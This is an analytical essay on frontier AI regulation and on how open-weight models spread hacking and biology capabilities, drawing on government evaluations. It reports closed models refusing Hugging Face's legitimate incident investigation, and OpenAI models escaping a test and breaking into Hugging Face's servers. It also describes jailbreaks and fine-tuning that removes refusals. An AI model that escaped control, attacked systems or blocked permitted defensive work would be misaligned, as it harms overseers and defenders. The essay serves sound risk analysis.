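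Congress has passed none of the main proposals for frontier AI. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were under discussion by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

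| Proposal | Who would test models | Condition for release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues describe no separate rules for open weights in any of the three, so a lot would depend on how the general rules apply to them. Approval before release, as in MONITOR, matters most for an open model because a regulator can't prevent copies after release. SAFE would almost immediately allow an emergency order to halt a model, which could shut down the developer's own service but wouldn't stop copies that other people already have.

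SAFE's liability rule could weigh heavily on open developers because it would make them responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a company fine-tunes an American open-weight model to manage its network, and the modified model breaks into another company's servers. If the law still treats it as the original developer's model, that developer is liable for a system it can't see or switch off. If it doesn't, the developer could avoid liability by publishing weights and letting others run them. Lawmakers would have to decide how much modification shifts responsibility away from the original developer.

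As introduced in July, the FRONTIER bill would have set national standards to replace a patchwork of state rules, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, a change that matters for newcomers. For now, state laws are the main American statutes on frontier safety, and a developer in Beijing with no American business has little reason to fear them.

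### Who asks for which rules

Critics say closed developers use safety as an excuse to shut out competitors. Stout argues that a ban on open weights would give a few American companies a legally protected market. In a reply to the July letter, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". It does want mandatory testing and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Masnick (2026) was unconvinced and wrote on Techdirt that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them [open-weights models] good".

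Masnick has a point, because the same rule can affect open and closed models very differently. Suppose a law requires developers to show that nobody can use their models to design biological weapons. Anthropic could comply by filtering requests on its own servers. Moonshot would have to release weights that stay safe even after someone fine-tunes them, and no known method guarantees that. In practice, the law would ban the most capable open models. This might be justified if the danger is real, but Anthropic would benefit either way.

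Anthropic's draft AI legislation leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected because the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The government would have had to convince a court that the risk was imminent and catastrophic. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) blamed the company's business interests for the lack of regulation in the bill. Anthropic promised to revise the draft, which doesn't look like an attempt to burden rivals with regulation. Anthropic could want light duties for itself and strict ones where open models compete with it, but the leaked bill is evidence only of the light duties.

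The opposite complaint is that companies defend openness to avoid responsibility for their products. Mistral is the best example. In late 2023, when the French startup was only months old, it lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was an adviser and shareholder. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position, and the final law had lighter duties and the exemption for open-source models. In February 2024, Mistral launched its strongest model as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. This angered some members of the European Parliament who had believed they were protecting an open European competitor.

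Mistral helped to shape a law in its first year, though the French government had its own reasons for wanting a national champion. In California, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, partly on the grounds that it would endanger open models. OpenAI and Google, which had no strong open-weight models to protect, opposed it too, while Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended version. The governor vetoed the bill. Companies' positions on it followed their views of regulation more closely than their release policies.

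### How large buyers and Beijing limit the newcomers

American companies that use Chinese models already set their own rules. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one. They decide where the models run, what data the models receive and which versions to trust, without any say from Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

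The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated these companies and published their findings on 20 November. In the foreword, the committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later funded a 5-billion-dollar programme to replace it. The chairmen think models pose a worse problem because developers can adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

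The comparison with Huawei is imperfect because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't need the developer for repairs or updates. The committees accept that running a model this way also greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. The model could still have hidden flaws or biases from its training. Careful testing is a better safeguard against these than knowing which country the model comes from, although the committees want both.

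None of the 12 recommendations reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) is law. They include a programme to build American open-weight models, inventories of the AI inside software products, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The contracting ban could have wide effects without restricting free speech. A software supplier with one federal customer might remove Qwen from its whole product to avoid maintaining two versions. If suppliers also removed DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, those companies would lose users even though Americans could still legally download the weights.

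The Chinese government has even more direct control over what Chinese developers publish. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but the committees also cite reports that the government has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. If it did, Moonshot and DeepSeek could no longer decide for themselves whether to release the weights of their best models.

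New companies have influenced safety rules, mostly by inventing practices that governments later copied. Anthropic, the most successful at this, has never released an open-weight model. Open-weight newcomers have had more influence over which models people can get than over how other developers make models safe. Mistral helped win an exemption, and Stability made open image models normal, but no other major developer is known to have adopted a safety practice because DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai introduced it. Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3 could become the first such practice if competitors also hold back weights when a model turns out to be good at hacking.

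## How released weights spread dangerous capabilities

Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was its last chance to control who could use the model's hacking capabilities. After a developer publishes weights, it can't choose who uses the model, see what they do with it or take it back. People misuse closed models too, so the added danger of open release depends on how well those controls prevent misuse and what attackers could do without the model.

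### From a coding skill to a private copy

Training a model to program better can also make it better at hacking, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Abdullahi suggests in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that general coding models may develop offensive abilities faster than people expect. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published in June 2026. The weights anyone could download in June were therefore only about two months of training away from a far more dangerous model. Few groups have staff, data and computing power comparable to Z.ai's, but some governments do.

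For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), US government testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, so Z.ai had no record of their requests. A criminal group could do the same if it could pay for the hardware. Many users instead rent an open model from a hosting company, which can screen requests and close accounts. But someone who loses an account with one host can go to another, and anyone with the hardware can host a downloaded model. A person banned by Anthropic can also try the cloud companies that resell Claude, but Anthropic chooses those companies.

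Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that fear of exposure had limited attackers' use of AI agents. Anyone who used a closed frontier model to break into a company risked revealing their techniques, goals and targets to the developer. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, in Saxe's view, because it was the first open model widely accepted as capable of long tasks. This is plausible but hard to prove. Criminals may also have been slow to adopt AI agents because the agents were new and older methods still made money.

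A downloaded model's trained refusals prevent less misuse than one might expect. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of 10 other tasks that involved writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Those tasks stated no malicious purpose. A security tester and a thief may need the same exploit, so a model that refuses requests based on their stated purpose will mostly stop people who announce bad intentions.

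Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that researchers have found this surprisingly easy and that no current method of protecting models from tampering withstands every attack. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

Model weights are hard to recall once they spread. In 2023, Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests. A developer that publishes weights deliberately has even less hope of recalling them, since it has invited everyone to copy them.

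### The AI Security Institute's July study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured how long open models take to match closed ones at hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

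The second test, called The Last Ones, is an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result on short tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
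| Result on the network attack | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a 100-million-token network run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Same run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $85 |
| Cost per short task | $6.12 | $0.28 |
| Same tasks with the closed model | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) |

AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. That range understates DeepSeek's lag. On the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. The evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from only two recent open models, and AISI had not published its 2025 measurements before.

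GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of the network attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long plan. If planning was the problem, ordinary training on long office or programming tasks might make a model better at hacking, even if its developer never trained it to hack.

The low prices would let an attacker try more often. One network run with Opus costs as much as 71 runs with V4-Pro, though repetition doesn't help if the model always gets stuck in the same place. The costs per short task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so they don't show what the hardest tasks would cost. AISI calculated them from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so an attacker's real costs could differ.

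AISI is more confident in its results on the short tasks than on the network attack, because it had few simulated networks to test on. The simulated attack is also easier than a real one, because the networks have deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. But AISI didn't adjust its set-up to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly, though refusals had little effect on the results.

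AISI also warned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next two major Chinese releases provided the first evidence.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between those dates. The two institutes used The Last Ones again, along with ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University. In ExploitBench, a model is given 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can for each. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact scores.

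| | ExploitBench score | Flaws that gave full control | Average step reached, out of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | 11 |

Models earn partial credit on ExploitBench for intermediate results, such as crashing the program, so Kimi K3's score doesn't mean that it could exploit a third of the flaws. It never reached the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target.

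Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. A single success says little about the true rate, which could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. But an attacker may need only one. If the true rate is 10 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

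In a real company, someone might notice the failed attempts before the tenth try. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

For these tests, the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the models' full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account would still face those safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so it might be more useful to that criminal than a stronger model that blocks the request.

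The Decoder suggests that the same filters may explain why Kimi K3 does worse at hacking than at general tasks. If Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, as the White House alleged, those answers would have contained little advanced hacking. A closed developer's safeguards would then also slow the spread of hacking skills to its imitators. But this explanation depends on an unproven allegation, and Moonshot may simply have trained the model less on security.

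Z.ai's GLM-5.3 went further a month later. In their September report for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues say it can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if people find GLM-5.3 alarming.

Other testers confirm that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, though. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model in this area. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing exploits. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular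 had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which could make it dangerous even to a user with good intentions.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Whether GLM-5.3 had fully caught up depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it where the closed frontier stood six to seven months before late August, which was before Mythos Preview. In Z.ai's own results, as reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was behind both at exploiting them. Z.ai presumably had to test the American models with their safeguards on, so refusals may have lowered their scores.

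In some tests, open models don't lag. dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes ten break-in scenarios based partly on flaws its researchers found, including one that let them take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM 5.1 did better on these scenarios than Opus 4.6. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found the newer GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. A lag of several months is an average over many tasks, and an attacker can choose to use an open model just for the tasks it does best.

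### The marginal risk of one kind of break-in

These tests measure what a model can do, not its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, gives a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk. Suppose a ransomware gang has bought a stolen password for a small company and wants to use Kimi K3 to take over the rest of the network, lock the company's files and demand payment.

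1. Describe the threat. This gang has money and a way in, but not enough skilled hackers.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Gangs already make such attacks with rented ransomware and hired specialists. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that victims paid them more than $800 million in 2024, before any open model could do most of the work.
3. List the existing defences. Software updates, two-step logins, offline backups and alarm systems stop many attacks, whether a person or a model carries them out.
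4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk. GLM-5.2, the best open model before Kimi K3, got only a third of the way through the simulated attack on average. Closed models do better than Kimi K3, but their developers might notice the gang and ban it. Kimi K3 therefore offers the gang something new, which is a fair chance of breaking into a weak network with no developer watching.
5. Ask how easily defenders could counter the added risk. The existing defences work against Kimi K3 as well, but small companies are the least likely to have them.
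6. State the assumptions. The estimate assumes that the gang can run such a large model, that a closed developer would have caught it, and that real networks resemble an undefended simulation.

The result is some added risk for small, badly protected companies and much less for a well-guarded bank. Suppose each attempt with a model costs the gang $100 and one in ten succeeds. A success then costs $1,000 on average, compared with $2,000 for a specialist who charges $100 an hour for 20 hours. Halving the cost wouldn't change the gang's business much by itself, but specialists are scarce, and a gang can run as many copies of a model as it can afford, so the number of attacks might grow by much more than the lower cost alone would explain.

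Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied their method to a cyber example and judged the marginal risk to be low. They were considering the models of early 2024, which could not have carried out a long attack on their own, so their conclusion is now more dated than their method.

The framework also doesn't specify which earlier models should count as the baseline. If each of five releases raises the number of successful attacks by 4 percent, each looks minor, but together they raise it by about 22 percent. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, another developer can release an equally capable model and truthfully say that it adds almost no risk. That argument is reasonable for a company deciding whether to release one model, but a government setting rules for all of them should compare the outcome with a world in which none of the five was released.

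### Crimes on record

The best-documented crimes involve image generators. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks sexual images of children, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in one month. It judged nearly 3,000 of those it examined to be illegal. Offenders mainly used Stable Diffusion, which they could run undetected on their own computers. Open weights added to the harm because the main closed image generators blocked such requests and could ban anyone who kept trying.

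There is much less evidence for language models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that hackers, probably from Russian military intelligence, had sent to government officials. The software used Alibaba's open Qwen model to write the commands it ran to collect information and files. Google's security researchers called it the first malware they had seen query a language model in a live operation. But the commands were routine, and the hackers could have written them in advance. They also accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's online service instead of running a private copy.

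A month later, the security company ESET said it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran on OpenAI's open gpt-oss model. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. In August 2026, the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. That is closer to what critics of open release fear, but an agent's software can be open-source even when the model it uses is closed.

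Shortly before October's wave of security problems, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. Others had expected far worse, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview.

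Then so many critical flaws in widely used software came to light that people began to talk of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. He cites an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. He points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, so finding the flaw is only one stage of an attack.

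Black October is poor evidence about open weights in particular. Lists of newly disclosed flaws include many that defenders reported to get them fixed, and they don't show which model, if any, helped find them. Lambert also mentions a large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he notes that the industry had a long history of thefts before AI.

The small number of recorded cases is weak evidence that open models are safe, because nobody can see what people do with private copies. Closed developers publish reports of misuse they find in their own logs, so closed models would account for most recorded cases even if criminals preferred open ones. Victims and insurers would still notice a sharp rise in damage, whatever model caused it. Lambert's observation about the quiet first month is therefore more informative than any count of known cases, though a month is a short time for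 criminals to adopt a new tool.

### Misuse and theft of closed models

Supporters of open release can point out that one of the most serious known cases of AI misuse involved a closed model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks* lists government agencies, financial institutions, technology firms and chemical manufacturers among the targets. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* reports that Claude carried out roughly 80 to 90 percent of the operation without direct human control, and that a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

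The case shows that a closed model's safeguards can fail against a determined attacker. But Anthropic noticed the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had used a private copy of an open model, its targets would have had to discover the attack by themselves. Closed access let the developer respond even after the model's refusals had failed, which supports Saxe's point about surveillance. But this only helps if the developer is watching closely, and nobody knows how many campaigns closed developers have missed.

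Thieves might also steal a closed model's weights, which would give them a private copy without filters, probably of a stronger model than any open one. A spy agency would have good reason to keep stolen weights to itself, so theft would usually give the model to one dangerous group rather than to all of them. The LLaMA leak shows that we can't rely on the weights staying with one group. The risk of theft is a good argument for better security at closed labs, but a weak one for publishing the weights, since that would give every potential thief a copy.

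Closed models can also cause harm that no user asked for, as OpenAI's did in July when they escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could at least shut those models down. A company that runs an open model can shut down its own copy too, but the model's developer can't shut down the copies other people run.

A better reply is that criminals already have other tools. Many attacks need only a stolen password or a careless employee, and criminals buy whatever works. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined two services sold to criminals under the name WormGPT and found that one used Mistral's open Mixtral and the other xAI's closed Grok. An open model may simply replace tools that a skilled gang already has. This argument is weaker for people who lack the skill to use those tools, and for tasks such as writing new exploits, which few criminals could do at any price.

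### From biological advice to a weapon

Biology needs separate treatment because the worst outcome is far worse and the evidence about open models is much weaker. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but less often than other Chinese models. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions could look dangerous on this test.

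Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made deliberately dangerous copies of it and measured their abilities. Even these copies did worse than o3, an earlier closed model, and were at most slightly better at biology than the open models available at the time. Open models have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.

Early research on open weights and biology often lacked a control group. In 2023, Anjali Gopal and colleagues gave volunteers a version of Meta's Llama 2 without its safeguards and asked them to find out how to obtain a pandemic virus. Some got nearly all the key information. But no group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment can't show what Llama added. The research institute RAND included such a group in a 2024 study and found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with and without a language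 model.

An attacker with a plan also has to get hold of the organism, keep it alive, produce enough of it and spread it effectively, all without attracting attention. Each stage takes equipment and practical skill that people usually learn by working beside someone who has it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used a chemical weapon.

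AI could help with some of that practical skill. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Jasper Götting and colleagues, covers laboratory problems that textbooks seldom discuss. OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. But answering such questions is easier than doing the work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Today's models are also much stronger than the ones used in the trial.

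With hacking, a developer can release a model, watch what happens and change course, because harm tends to come as many separate incidents that people can learn from. A biological attack might come without such warning, and the developer could not withdraw the model afterwards. The practical barriers to a biological attack may also fall while the weights remain available. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper or easier to use, a model that offers an amateur little help in 2026 could become more dangerous without anyone changing it.

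## Whether defenders can prepare before open models catch up

Open models have so far reached each level of hacking skill months after closed ones. During those months, a software company can have the best closed model search its products for flaws, then fix them before criminals can download a model that would find the same ones. AISI describes the lag as "a preparation time" for defenders. The lag helps only if defenders can get access to the closed model and repair their systems before open models catch up.

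Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to a group of companies that included Amazon, Apple, JPMorgan and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* quotes Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' technology chief, as estimating that organisations had a "narrow three-to-five-month window" to get ahead of attackers. His estimate was about right, although he had a reason to stress the urgency because his company sells security products. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview.

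### From the Zero Energy result to a date

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weakness in its earlier networks for models to find, but not in this one.

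| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same help. No security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection or do damage on a live network. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than this test required.

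OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and published the safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If open models still lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June. The later dates are more plausible for this kind of attack, because the best open model in AISI's July study was almost 7 months behind on a simulated network. The NCSC expects open models to have comparable abilities sometime in 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

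GPT-6 Astra already solved every run it completed, so the lead over open models began in September. By the time AISI published the results, nearly three months of defenders' time to prepare had passed.

AISI warned in July that the lag may not hold. It is based only on how long followers took to catch up with models released by February, and a later advance might depend on computing power or training methods that followers can't copy as quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32 percent in July. An open model would have to match Astra's score by early April to keep the lag within seven months.

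The projection could also be too slow. AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year, and Kimi K3 completed the older test network about three months after the first closed model did, though in only one of ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar result on another set of long attacks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the summer, but the best closed models were still more reliable. The lead of closed models is therefore shorter when measured by first success than by success in most attempts. Defenders should probably plan around the first success, since criminals can repeat a cheap attack.

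### How quickly organisations repair software

Organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a known flaw, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's report on the latest annual study by the telecoms company Verizon. If closed models had a lead of four months (about 122 days), and one took 30 days to find a flaw and the software's developer took another 30 to write and test the fix, an organisation patching at the median speed would finish 19 days before an open model could find the same flaw.

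Half of repairs take longer than the median, however, and many flaws are never fixed. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26 percent of the entries on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use, down from 38 percent. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that the median organisation also faced about 50 percent more critical flaws than the year before, and that backlogs have forced some bug-reporting programmes to close, including the one for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool.

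So a model that finds flaws faster can lengthen the queue without making anyone safer. A published patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and look for organisations that haven't installed the new one. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours, and to take old systems offline if they can't be patched.

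Software developers have used the lead well so far. NCSC head Richard Horne said in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

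Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed their low cost largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This is some of the best evidence that criminals use open models, but resellers provide illicit access to closed ones, and the NCSC didn't say which mattered more. The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly all of the incidents. The victims had had years to prepare, so a few more months might not have helped them much.

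### The break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open release argue that defenders need open models too. Their best example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI models that had escaped from a test got into the company's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models they were, describes the attack. A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and used them to move through several internal systems over a weekend.

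Hugging Face's own AI tools flagged the intrusion. Its staff first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with closed models. Reconstructing the attack meant submitting the intruder's actual commands and exploits, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would normally take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

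Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards can lock out a defender during an emergency and that an open model can be a good substitute, but one case can't show how often this happens or whether open models help defenders more than they help attackers. The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its business also depends on sharing open models. It had the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice, which a small hospital lacks.

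A closed developer could prevent some of these refusals by approving investigators in advance. OpenAI does this through its Daybreak programme, which gives vetted security users a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses less. But an organisation would have to apply before it was attacked, and it would still be sending sensitive data to another company.

GLM-5.2 was also months behind the frontier, but it was good enough because Hugging Face needed a model that could understand an attack, which is easier than inventing one. The case therefore supports having a capable open model available, but gives much less reason to publish the weights of the world's best hacking model.

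### When publication favours defence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe explain what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little if they would have made the discovery anyway or lack the skill to use it. Defenders gain a lot if the discovery is new to them and they have people who can work on a solution, provided that a good solution exists and they can get it to everyone at risk.

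Software usually meets these last two conditions. Once a developer learns of a flaw, it can often write a fix within days and send it to millions of computers, so security researchers commonly tell the developer about a flaw and wait before publishing the details. In biology, a description of how to make a virus more dangerous may help attackers long before anyone has a remedy. Britain and the United States authorised their first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. Health workers then had to vaccinate people one at a time.

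Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying the customs of computer security to AI research in general, because many misuses of AI exploit things that are hard to fix, such as people's willingness to believe a fake video. Releasing a model's weights also differs from reporting a software flaw, because a report identifies exactly what the developer needs to repair. Released weights let both attackers and defenders search for flaws, and the defenders still have to make the repairs.

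Lead time also affects who gains from an open release. When an open model catches up with a closed one, a bank that already uses the closed model to find flaws gains little, but a criminal who couldn't use it gains a great deal. Open weights most help defenders who lack approval to use closed models or can't afford them.

Attackers also find AI easier to use, even in software. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, pointed out that an attacking program gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't. A defensive program has no such signal, and a mistake can shut down the system it should protect, so a person has to approve its actions (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Chismon was describing the near future. In the longer run, developers might find most flaws before they sell a product, which would avoid many emergency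 repairs.

### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that critics of open weights should not use their political influence to seek a ban before anything has gone badly wrong. He observes that the public hates to pay for preparation but reacts strongly, even excessively, once a disaster has begun. By this reasoning, using that influence on prevention is worthwhile only if waiting for the first limited harm would leave too little time to act.

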